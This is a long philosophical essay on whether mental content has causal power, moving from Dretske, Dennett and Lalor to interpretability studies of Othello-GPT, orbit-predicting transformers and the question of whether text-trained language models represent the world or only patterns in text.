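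*It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) sets out the worry that a belief may move the body because of its physical properties, so that what it is about makes no difference. It uses two comparisons from the literature. A brick breaks a window because of its weight and speed, not because it came from Hoboken. A shopkeeper accepts a genuine $20 note because of how it looks, and would accept a good forgery for the same reason. In the fable, English speakers could start using "whales" to mean bats. "Whales don't fly" would then be false, but it would still turn on the red light.

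Dennett answers in his fable that pressing *a* causes the red flash as certainly as turning the ignition key starts a car. If the wire had carried one pulse for *a* and two for *b*, everyone would have called the system causal, and an absurdly roundabout mechanism is no less causal. In a later reply that rsbakker quotes, Dennett says that science routinely uses causal notions above the physical level. For instance, a blush can serve as an embarrassment detector without anyone first having to describe embarrassment in terms of nerve cells.

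The critics can accept that this establishes that the button causes the flash. They deny that truth is the property that makes the difference. We can make a sentence false by changing its words or by changing the world. Changing "Bats can fly" to "Cats can fly" changes the light. But if Spain moved its capital to Barcelona tomorrow, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would become false, and box B would go on flashing red until someone corrected its database. Truth therefore makes a difference to the light only to the extent that differences in truth come with differences in what reaches the box. A monkey's eyes keep giving it information about leopards, so changes in the world affect what it does next. The fable leaves out this connection, so it isn't the best example of content with causal power.

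Dretske thought that meaning itself should help to explain behaviour, not just correlate reliably with its causes, and Lalor describes how he tried to show this. Let A be a state in an animal's brain and B the movement it causes. Dretske grants that A's meaning doesn't explain why A causes B on a particular occasion, since an event with the same physical properties and no meaning would have had the same effect. But its meaning can explain why states of type A cause movements of type B at all. The monkey's leopard state causes climbing because, in the past, that state indicated leopards and climbing saved monkeys from them. For Dretske, behaviour is the process of A's causing B, so two women can make the same movements but behave differently if one is running from a rhino and the other is trying to win a race.

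Dretske's answer gives meaning a real role, but only in the past. What earlier states indicated explains how the monkey's brain came to have its present wiring, and that wiring causes what the monkey does now. Dennett accepted a similar limit. In a passage Lalor quotes, he says that "meanings cannot directly cause things to happen", although evolution and learning can make them correspond reliably to physical structures that do.

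Colin Allen tries to show that present meaning matters indirectly. Forged notes buy things only because most notes are genuine, and if forgeries became common, shopkeepers would stop trusting any notes. Likewise, a brain state without its usual content might have its usual effects only because most states of that type do have that content. Lalor has some sympathy with this argument but thinks Allen, like Dretske and Dennett, concedes too much.

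### Lalor's drive to the Pacific

Lalor thinks the mistake is to concede that a mental state's causal powers depend only on what is inside the head. He describes Thrifty Theo, who wants to buy briquets for his grill. Theo doesn't know that they consist of compressed coal dust and couldn't identify one. He can still get them, because he can look up a dealer in the phone book and the dealer knows what they are. What Theo's desire can bring about therefore depends partly on phone books and dealers. This involves no action at a distance, since everything in the chain is physical and acts on its neighbours.

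Theo sets off from Missouri to see the Pacific. On a distant planet, a twin whose brain is in exactly the same state sets off for what people there call "the Pacific". Theo's Route 66 runs through Oklahoma and New Mexico, while his twin's turns up into that planet's "Colorado". Their brain states soon differ too, because they read different signs and make different turns. We can't predict which ocean Theo will reach from an inventory of his brain in Missouri, because it would fit his twin equally well. We can predict it from his intention to see the Pacific, provided that he can drive and read a map.

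Lalor puts this in terms of screening off. A factor C screens off D from an effect E if, once we know C, learning D makes no difference to how likely E is:

P(E | C, D) = P(E | C).

Dretske thinks that a state's physical properties screen off its meaning from its effects, but Lalor thinks that Theo's intention to get to the beach screens off the details of his brain from his behaviour. If a road is closed, Theo will take another, and different brain events will still get him there.

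The two claims can both be true because they concern different effects. If E is the next contraction of a muscle in Theo's arm, the present state of his nerves and muscles determines it, and adding that he is thinking of the Pacific changes nothing. If E is Theo's arrival at the Pacific, the particular nerve signals matter very little as long as his skills are intact. Lalor's reply is convincing about arrivals and purchases, which are what we usually want beliefs and desires to explain. It doesn't show that content has a further effect on the muscle, so it won't satisfy a critic who demands one.

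The critic might also suggest that a lasting pattern in Theo's brain, equivalent to the words "Go to the Pacific", explains the whole journey without any appeal to meaning. Lalor answers that the twin may have exactly the same pattern, and that it leads him to a different ocean. The critic can reply that identical keys also open different doors if someone changes the locks, and that we needn't credit the keys with different powers. This disagreement is partly about what counts as a power of the brain state and what counts as a fact about its surroundings. But even someone who counts everything outside the skull as surroundings has to mention the Pacific to explain why all of Theo's detours end at the same coast.

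Lalor's explanation depends on feedback. If Theo takes the wrong exit, he learns of his mistake from a road sign and turns round. Box B gets no such correction. Once Bo has stopped adding entries, events in Spain can affect it only if someone sends it a sentence, and if that sentence contradicts the database, box B will flash green and keep its old entry.

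## A network trained on Othello moves

Bo typed the facts into box B's database, so a critic can say that the entries only copy Bo's beliefs. This objection doesn't apply to the neural network in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained it to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then searched its internal activity for a representation of the board.

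In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 grid that starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show which colour disc is on each square.

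The network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models. It receives a list of moves such as "C5, C6, D6" and assigns each of the 60 squares where a player could place a disc a probability of being the next move. The input represents these squares as 60 arbitrary symbols and doesn't indicate that C4 is next to B4. In each of eight layers, the network computes 512 numbers for every move in the list, using the numbers for that move and the earlier moves. Its connection strengths start out random. Training compares each prediction with the move that came next and adjusts the strengths slightly to raise the probability the network assigns to that move.

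The move list is the proximal input, but the board position is the condition that matters, because whether a move is legal depends on the position and whose turn it is. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that a list determines a position only together with a convention that ties each word to a square and a rule for updating the board. The network receives neither the convention nor the rule.

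Li and colleagues trained one network on 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random, and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. The first network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained a third network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

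### Finding the board and changing it

Li and colleagues used probes to look for the board state in the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier, trained separately from the network, that predicts a property from that activity. Each probe used the 512 numbers from one layer to classify a given square as empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on the same layer of an untrained network.

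The comparison with the untrained network matters because the move list already determines the board. A powerful enough probe could work out the position from a copy of the list, and we would then learn nothing about the network from the probe's success. These probes did badly on the untrained network, so the trained network must have done much of the computation needed to get from the moves to the position.

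*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which you are playing Othello and a creature keeps calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. This suggests that the creature bases its calls on the seeds, but to check, you would have to move a seed and see whether the next call changes.

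Li and colleagues did the equivalent inside the network. After giving it part of a game, they adjusted the numbers in a middle layer until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer because the network could otherwise restore the old colour from information it still had about earlier moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Errors averaged 2.68 per case without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

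They also tested 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game had led to such a position, so the network can't have been matching it to a familiar one.

### "Mine" and "yours"

A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the network's activations. Li and colleagues succeeded only with more complicated probes, and concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. Linear probes for black, white and empty were right about 75% of the time. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99.6%.

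A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. To recover a disc's colour, a probe must combine whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do this, because changing either one reverses the answer.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner or erase the disc by adding a single list of numbers to the activity in each layer. Changing the owner left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing the disc left 0.02.

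This code suits the network's task because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, so legality depends on who owns each disc and not on its colour. That fits Millikan's advice to look at what the consumer of a state needs. Here the consumer is whatever later part of the network uses the encoded board to make predictions.

Later work broadly confirms the result. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar board features. Their method matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, which makes it harder to argue that the board information came from a trained probe rather than from the models. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which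 the network first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues found, however, that in the second half of a game, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole position. Changing the internal board still changed the network's endgame predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network seems to use the board alongside other methods.

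### Different histories of one position

Othello allows a direct test of Dennett's second clause, that a response should ignore irrelevant changes in the signal. If Black plays C5, White C6 and Black D6, the position is the same as after D6, C6 and C5, and White's only legal replies are C4 and E6. A network that tracks the position should therefore treat the two sequences alike.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a measure. They picked a position and two histories that led to it, and sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first history. The network passed only if it also gave every move in those continuations a probability above 1% after the second history. A network that treated all histories alike would pass, so they also checked whether the network could tell different positions apart.

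The test needs long continuations because a network can predict the next move well without tracking the board. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version with columns 1,000 discs high. A network that always gave each column a probability of one seventh would carry no information about the board, but it would be right in more than 99% of positions because a move is legal unless its column is full.

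They applied the tests to both of Li's networks and to new ones trained on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start and a destination, then directions such as "north" and "east". In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Training data | Treats histories of one position alike | Tells different positions apart |
|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 |
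| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random Othello games does almost exactly what the second clause requires. The street networks do much worse, although nearly all their next turns are valid and a linear probe identifies the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The probe is right 99% of the time for the network trained on random routes. That network always treats equivalent routes alike when the test covers only the next turn, but it fails half the time on longer continuations. A probe can therefore find the right information in a network whose behaviour doesn't consistently reflect it.

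These failures had practical effects. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of the shortest-route network's turns with other valid ones, only 8% of its routes remained valid, compared with 99% without replacements. In Othello, the same proportion of random replacements left 5% of the championship network's games legal, compared with 97% of the other network's.

Random games and routes reach the same position in many ways, whereas experts and taxi drivers keep to a few. This variety may be why training on random data gave better results. Dretske similarly argued that a state is more plausibly about something distant if it can be reached in many ways.

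The championship network's score of zero may exaggerate its failure, however, because the test positions came from random games, which look nothing like expert play. The order of earlier moves doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it can help the network predict the next move, since it may show what kind of player is about to move.

### New tasks and orbits

A network might track the board when predicting moves but fail to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They labelled each Othello board 0 or 1 at random, trained networks on a small sample of the labels, and checked how the networks labelled new move lists. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, for treating move lists that lead to the same board alike, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71.

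The trained networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

The disjunction problem arises again here, because the internal state might represent this board or only that the board is one of those that allow certain moves. The coarser content would be enough for the original task, since a transformer has access to all the moves so far at every step and needn't store a complete board. But Li's interventions count against the view that the state represents only which moves are legal. Changing the represented owner of one square altered the predictions as the rules require given the other squares, which a mere list of legal moves couldn't explain. The networks in the 2025 study had also learned the game less well,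 since their top predictions were legal only about 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead found formulas such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), with a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network relied on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

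Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the input. The earlier study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an arbitrary code, so neighbouring places began with unrelated codes. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, then varied how many past positions the network could use.

A linear probe could recover the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly from a network given 100 past positions (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the force less well (about 0.9). It could recover the force almost perfectly from a network given only two positions (0.999), but the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The network with the longer history seemed to continue an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler might have done, and it made better predictions. A network may therefore track something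 real about an orbit even without Newton's forces. But these results come only from probes, and both networks carried a good deal of information about both properties, so the results don't establish which property either network used.

### Shea's three conditions

Nicholas Shea's theory of representation says what a network would need besides information. In outline, it has three conditions:

1. The system has a task function, meaning an outcome that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping an organism alive.
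2. An internal state either carries information about a condition, by correlating with it, or mirrors its structure. The system must be able to exploit this relation.
3. The use of that relation helps to explain how the system performs its task function.

On this theory, correct representations help to explain success at the task, and incorrect ones help to explain failure.

Othello-GPT plausibly meets all three conditions. Each move in the random games was chosen with equal probability from the legal moves, so the network predicts them best by spreading probability evenly over the legal moves. Training is therefore the stabilising process, and producing legal moves is the outcome it stabilised. That outcome is robust because the network also succeeds in games it has never encountered. The probes provide evidence for the second condition, and the interventions for the third. The engineers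 chose the task but didn't assign functions to particular internal states. Those states acquired their functions through learning, as Dretske required of an artefact with original intentionality.

But Dennett's formula also mentions improving a system's prospects, and the network has no prospects to improve. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that less successful models soon fall out of use, which is a kind of selection. Shea's theory doesn't need this comparison, though, because learning from feedback is enough to give a system a task function.

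The evidence that the network exploits a structural correspondence is weaker. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes as one point per square, and the points formed a rough version of the board's grid. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and looks for structure that a set of separate probes would miss. However, Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such correspondences are easy to find, and that one can count towards content only if its accuracy helps to explain success. Li's interventions changed who owned a square but left the grid-like arrangement unchanged, so they don't show that the arrangement contributes to the network's success.

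A correspondence can also fit more than one thing. Swapping Othello's rows and columns turns C5 into E3 and D6 into F4, but the starting position stays the same and every legal game remains legal. The word "C5" could therefore stand for the square C5 or for E3, as long as the other words change to match, and nothing in the training lists shows which. The internal board mirrors the real one equally well either way. "C5" stands for the square C5 only because of the convention people use to write down games.

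Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying representation to success. A traveller who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Yetman requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, whether successful or not. If someone reversed Othello-GPT's output so that it reliably favoured illegal moves, its internal board would be as accurate as before. Shea can accept this example, because the internal board would have acquired its function during the original training. Yetman's objection would be stronger if the network had never succeeded at anything.

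### What a probe can't show

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property.

A successful probe establishes only the first. If Z is the property and h is the activity, the information that h carries about Z is

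I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains given the activity. A probe's expected loss, a measure of how badly its probabilities fit the truth, can't be lower than H(Z|h). Suppose a square is equally likely to be mine, yours or empty, which is about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A probe with a loss of 0.10 bits then shows that the activity carries at least 1.48 bits about the square. A probe with a high loss shows very little, since a different probe might do better, as happened when Nanda and colleagues changed the labels.

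*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that probes are directly relevant if representing something means carrying information about it. But information alone doesn't separate the board from the many other things that correlate with the network's activity. Landau and Keren cite a proof that the number of possible chance correlations grows with network size. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, warns that it isn't obvious what one can infer from a probe's success.

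To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding would remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the network performs worse. This is difficult because researchers don't know how the later layers read the information, so they have to remove it so thoroughly that no plausible probe can detect it. The same numbers also carry information about other properties, which the change may damage. Li's interventions avoid much of this difficulty. They replaced one state of a square with another, and the network then predicted almost exactly the moves that were legal on the new board, a result that accidental damage is very unlikely to have caused.

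They also show how the network can misrepresent the board. In one of Li's examples, the disc on E6 is white, but the altered activity makes the rest of the network treat it as black. The internal board then doesn't match the game in the move list, and some of the predicted moves are illegal in that game. Harding also allows for errors when nothing inside the system has gone wrong but its inputs have changed. If two players agreed to start with an extra black disc in a corner, their move list could lead to a position the network couldn't track. Its internal board would be wrong for much the same reason that a bacterium's heading is wrong beside a bar magnet.

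The errors in Li's experiment are artificial, like the snapping that Ewert produced with an electrode. Errors that the network makes on its own would be better evidence that misrepresentation explains its failures. When it predicts an illegal move, researchers could check whether the probes decode a board on which that move would be legal. If they do, and correcting the mistaken square also corrects the prediction, the error in the internal board caused the illegal prediction. If the internal board is already right, the problem is in how the later layers use it, as with a monkey that registers a leopard and walks towards it. The championship network would be a good one to test, since about one in twenty of its top predictions was illegal.

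## Language models and the world beyond text

Under the rules of Othello, a list of moves determines the whole position, so Othello-GPT's input contained everything it needed to track the board. Sentences about coconuts don't determine what coconuts are like, and a language model trained only on text has received the word "coconut" many thousands of times without ever encountering a coconut. Its internal states may therefore track only how people use the word. Williams calls such a model text-bound because its inputs, outputs and almost all of its training consist of text.

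In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned this worry into a thought experiment. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages along an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. The octopus can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it can't connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

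They also expected the castaways to detect the octopus. If one asked how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus would have nothing useful to send, since it has never perceived any of the parts. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice that the octopus is answering. The argument then makes no prediction about behaviour and rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages have only the meaning that the castaways read into them.

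On Grice's analysis, the octopus probably means nothing by "coconut", because it may not know that the signals are messages. But a creature can have internal states about a thing without meaning anything by a signal, as the monkey does when it sees a leopard. The octopus could therefore have internal states about coconuts even if it doesn't speak English.

### Contact at second hand

Williams notes that the octopus argument is strongest if a state can be about coconuts only through a causal or informational link with them. Even then, the octopus has an indirect link. The castaway sees a coconut fall and types the word, and the pulses reach the octopus. The monkey's contact with the leopard is also indirect, through light that the leopard reflects.

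The chain through the castaway is much less reliable, though. People write about coconuts that they ate last year, hope to find tomorrow or have made up for a story, so there may well be no coconut nearby when "coconut" appears in a message. Williams considers this a serious obstacle to basing a model's content on correlations between words and things.

Patterns across many messages may depend on coconuts more reliably than any single word does. Castaways write that coconuts float, crack on rocks and hurt when they land on someone's head, and they write this because coconuts behave that way. This suggests looking for content in how a model's states relate to one another rather than in what causes each of them.

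### More than a look-up table

Yetman argues that in some key cases, only representations can explain a language model's answers, and that the model could not have found those answers in the huge amount of text it may have memorised.

Exact look-up can't fully explain how a language model responds to prompts. If a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10²⁰ sensible strings of twenty words. Ten trillion words of training text contain at most 10¹³ such strings, so most prompts of that length will be new to the model. A defender of look-up can answer that the model finds near matches, but must then explain what makes two strings near. Similar appearance is neither necessary nor sufficient for similar meaning. Box B's inputs, for example, looked different but agreed in meaning.

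Yetman gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the printer's ink as well as the streets, but a walker who uses the map does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

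Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a language model's representations are about the world or only about text. The four conditions alone can't settle this, since "feature" may refer to a feature of the world or of text. A state might satisfy all four because it helps the model predict which words follow "coconut".

### Maps of colour, place and time

Researchers have found structural correspondences between language models and several parts of the world. In an early result that Williams describes, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". Abdou and colleagues gave three text-trained models prompts containing colour words and compared the models' internal activity with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but statistically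 significant. Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events. Events fell in date order along one direction in a model's activity.

As with the Othello network, these correspondences don't by themselves show that the models represent colours, places and dates. Williams points out that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the asteroids wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

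The model may instead mirror the statistics of language, which in turn mirror the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in overlapping contexts partly because the colours are similar, so a model that tracked only those contexts would match the colours as a side effect. This is the distality problem again, with patterns of word use in place of patterns of light.

Williams asks whether a language model's processing is sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and whether the model's success depends on how well those relations match the world.

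Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found some evidence of sensitivity when they studied how models answer questions about capital cities. In certain layers, the model added a particular list of numbers to its activity, which changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while the provisional answer was "China", the answer moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it only made the right city more probable. Still, the result suggests that a single internal relation plays a similar role for many countries.

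### When Warsaw stops being the capital

Showing that success depends on the world is harder, because we first have to say what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly, and for a while most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that nobody has retrained does the same. It is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word that people would write.

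Like Shea, Williams identifies a model's task by examining the process that stabilised its behaviour. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), much as Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move. Pre-training rewards a false continuation of a sentence if it is the most probable one. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

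Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. If people prefer helpful and honest answers, the model comes to produce certain answers partly because they are true. Williams thinks such a model can acquire the task of giving true answers.

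Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion by asking what connects a model's states to the world. They start from Stevan Harnad's puzzle about someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only ties one kind of representation to another, without explaining what makes the sensory ones about anything. They think the connection that matters is reference, the relation by which the name "Paris" picks out the city. They argue that models can acquire it through the right causal history, especially through human feedback, even without senses or a body.

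*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the objection that models might be just as successful without reference to the world. If so, reference wouldn't explain their success. Anyone who claims that models refer to the world therefore needs to find a difference that reference makes, though the objection doesn't show that models lack reference.

Human feedback also leaves a disjunction between true answers and answers that raters accept. Raters can reward only what they believe or can check, so if they all think Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney". The process may therefore select for accepted answers, which are true when the raters are well informed. One can reply that the raters were trying to reward truth, so an accepted falsehood is a failure of the process. But this makes the model's content depend on the raters' intentions, much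 as the coin detector's content depended on the franchise holder.

Some training avoids this dependence on opinion by rewarding models for writing programs that pass tests when a computer runs them. If a program crashes, the model gets no reward, even if everybody expected the program to work. The model still receives only text, but the results of running its programs, rather than anyone's opinion, determine which of its habits training reinforces.

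### An experiment with two maps

Williams proposes a way to test whether a model relies on a correspondence with the world or with patterns in text. Some countries appear in text more often with a famous city than with their capital, as Australia may with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos. Word associations therefore differ from the real relations between countries and capitals. An experimenter could adjust a model's activity to match one set of relations more closely, then the other, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more.

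The measure of success has to suit the model's training. The experimenter should count probable continuations as successes for a model that has only been pre-trained, and true answers as successes for one trained to answer truthfully. A pre-trained model might still use an accurate representation of geography even when the probable continuation is false. For example, to continue a story about a character who is bad at geography, it could start from a country's real capital and then give a different city.

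Chen and colleagues have done part of this experiment. They used probes to find directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they pushed the activity for a city away from its correct position, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. The spatial correspondence therefore seems to affect the models' answers. But neither model had learned from human feedback, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured the probability of the answers rather than their truth. They also didn't test the rival map of word associations. Text-only models may represent the world in this way, but nobody has ruled out the alternative.

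### Differences that no text reveals

A mathematical result shows which distinctions a model can learn from text, however large it is. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, begins with a finite set of world states. In each state w, people continue a context c with certain probabilities, written P_w(· | c). Two states are linguistically equivalent if

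P_w₁(· | c) = P_w₂(· | c) for every context c.

No text can then distinguish the two states. An encoding assigns an internal code to each world state and merges two states if it gives them the same code. An encoding is faithful to a particular body of training text if it merges only states that the contexts in that text don't separate.

Suppose the coconuts on an island are either ripe or unripe, and an oyster on the sea bed either contains a pearl or doesn't, with all four combinations equally likely. Nothing anyone writes depends on what is in the oyster. The next word after "For supper we had" is either "coconut" or "fish", and the probability of "coconut" is 0.9 if the coconuts are ripe and 0.1 if they aren't. The table gives the average loss in bits for the best possible predictions from each encoding.

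| What the encoding keeps apart | Loss | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Pearl and no pearl | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Ripe and unripe | 0.47 | 0 |
| All four states | 0.47 | 0 |

Even someone who knew the state of the island couldn't predict every supper, so 0.47 bits of the loss are unavoidable. An encoding that merges ripe with unripe has to predict "coconut" half the time, and this costs a further 0.53 bits. Dalla Riva proves the general version. If W is the world state, C the context, Y the next token and X the code, the lowest possible loss is

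H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the world state is known. The second is the information about the world that the next token could still add once the context and the code are known. This second term is zero exactly when the encoding is faithful. The simplest faithful encoding in the example separates ripe from unripe and leaves out the pearl.

A diver who opened the oyster could tell apart states that the text doesn't distinguish. Training text can also omit differences that language could express. If the castaways never mention whether the island's spring is salty, a model could predict their messages perfectly without distinguishing salty from fresh, and then do badly when a thirsty visitor asks about the water. Dalla Riva points out that later training can supply some missing distinctions. For example, whether a long proof is valid may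 have little effect on its next word but a large effect on whether the model passes a mathematics test.

The theorem gives a precise reason why predicting text can preserve distinctions in the world. It doesn't refute the octopus argument, because it separates world states only by their effects on text. In the example, "the coconuts are ripe" and "the castaways tend to write 'coconut'" divide the possibilities in the same way, so an encoding that is faithful to one is faithful to the other, and the loss gives no reason to prefer the first as its content. Dalla Riva's experiments confirm the mathematics in small models, but they don't help decide between the two contents, because their world states are the languages of texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and the language of a passage is a fact about the text.

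A speaker's intention is especially hard to recover from text. A builder who shouts "Slab!" may mean "Bring me the stone slab", and an apprentice can tell this from the situation. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) offers a proof that systems trained on words without such context learn an impoverished representation of intended meaning. The result limits what these systems can learn about what speakers mean, which Grice called nonnatural meaning, even if they track objects such as coconuts well.

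### Encoding or representing

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) doubts that such evidence shows that models have moved from encoding to representing. A statistical encoding compresses regularities in data, and a network's operations on it may respond only to its position in a statistical space. A representation, in Wu's sense, stands for something, and the system's use of it is sensitive to what it stands for. It can also be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers, so the error isn't just an observer's judgement. On this view, a simple state could count as a representation even if a very complicated encoding does not.

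Wu mainly objects that existing theories can't explain how a system first comes to have such representations. Teleosemantics relies on selected mechanisms whose states guide behaviour. Wu accepts that natural selection needs no representations, but argues that a system whose states guide behaviour in the right way is already organised to use content, so the theory would assume what it has to explain.

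The bacterium suggests a reply to Wu, because we can describe without mentioning content how its magnet turns the cell, how its flagella push it along and why this kept its ancestors alive. Millikan can then add her account of truth and error to this description. Her opponents may deny that the result is content, but she hasn't assumed content from the start. Wu's complaint is stronger if "use" means using a state *as* a representation, but a defender of teleosemantics shouldn't mean that.

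Wu's third mark is demanding because it requires error to show up within the system. On Millikan's theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes a mistake whether or not anything in the frog registers it. If representation requires error to register, the frog may not represent flies at all. A language model that tests a program it has written and then corrects it might come closer to meeting the requirement than the frog.

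Wu's distinction suggests an experiment that separates wording from content to see which one a model follows. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks with invented languages, in which a model has to apply unfamiliar rules. The models behaved in ways that meaning seemed to mediate, but they did better when the rules reused familiar tokens with some of their familiar meaning or function. Text divided into tokens in very unusual ways took more computation. So a change that is irrelevant to the meaning can still affect performance, which counts against the models by Dennett's second clause. It doesn't show that they lack content, since people also find familiar words easier. Similarly, Holway and Boring's observers judged size less well in a dark tunnel, but that doesn't show that they never saw size.

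### States that track truth

Box B flashed red for sentences it classed as true, whatever their subject. Several researchers have looked for an internal state in language models that responds to true sentences in the same way. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on a model's activity as it processed true and false statements, then tested the probe on statements about a new topic, where it did much better than chance.

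Such a probe depends on people to label the statements. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels by using a statement and its negation, which can't both be true. Let p₊ be the probe's output for the statement and p₋ its output for the negation. They trained the probe to minimise

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to about 1, and the second is small if either output is close to 0. The hope was that only truth would fit this pattern.

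Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised two objections. First, probes they trained on ordinary statements did badly on versions containing "not", though a state that tracked truth should have reversed when the statement was negated. Second, they argued that many properties besides truth, such as being widely believed, fit Burns's pattern. The loss formula rewards consistency and confidence, and a probe's answers can have both even when they match a popular error. A probe that gives 0.95 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.05 to its negation has a loss of only 0.0025, the same as if the two numbers were swapped.

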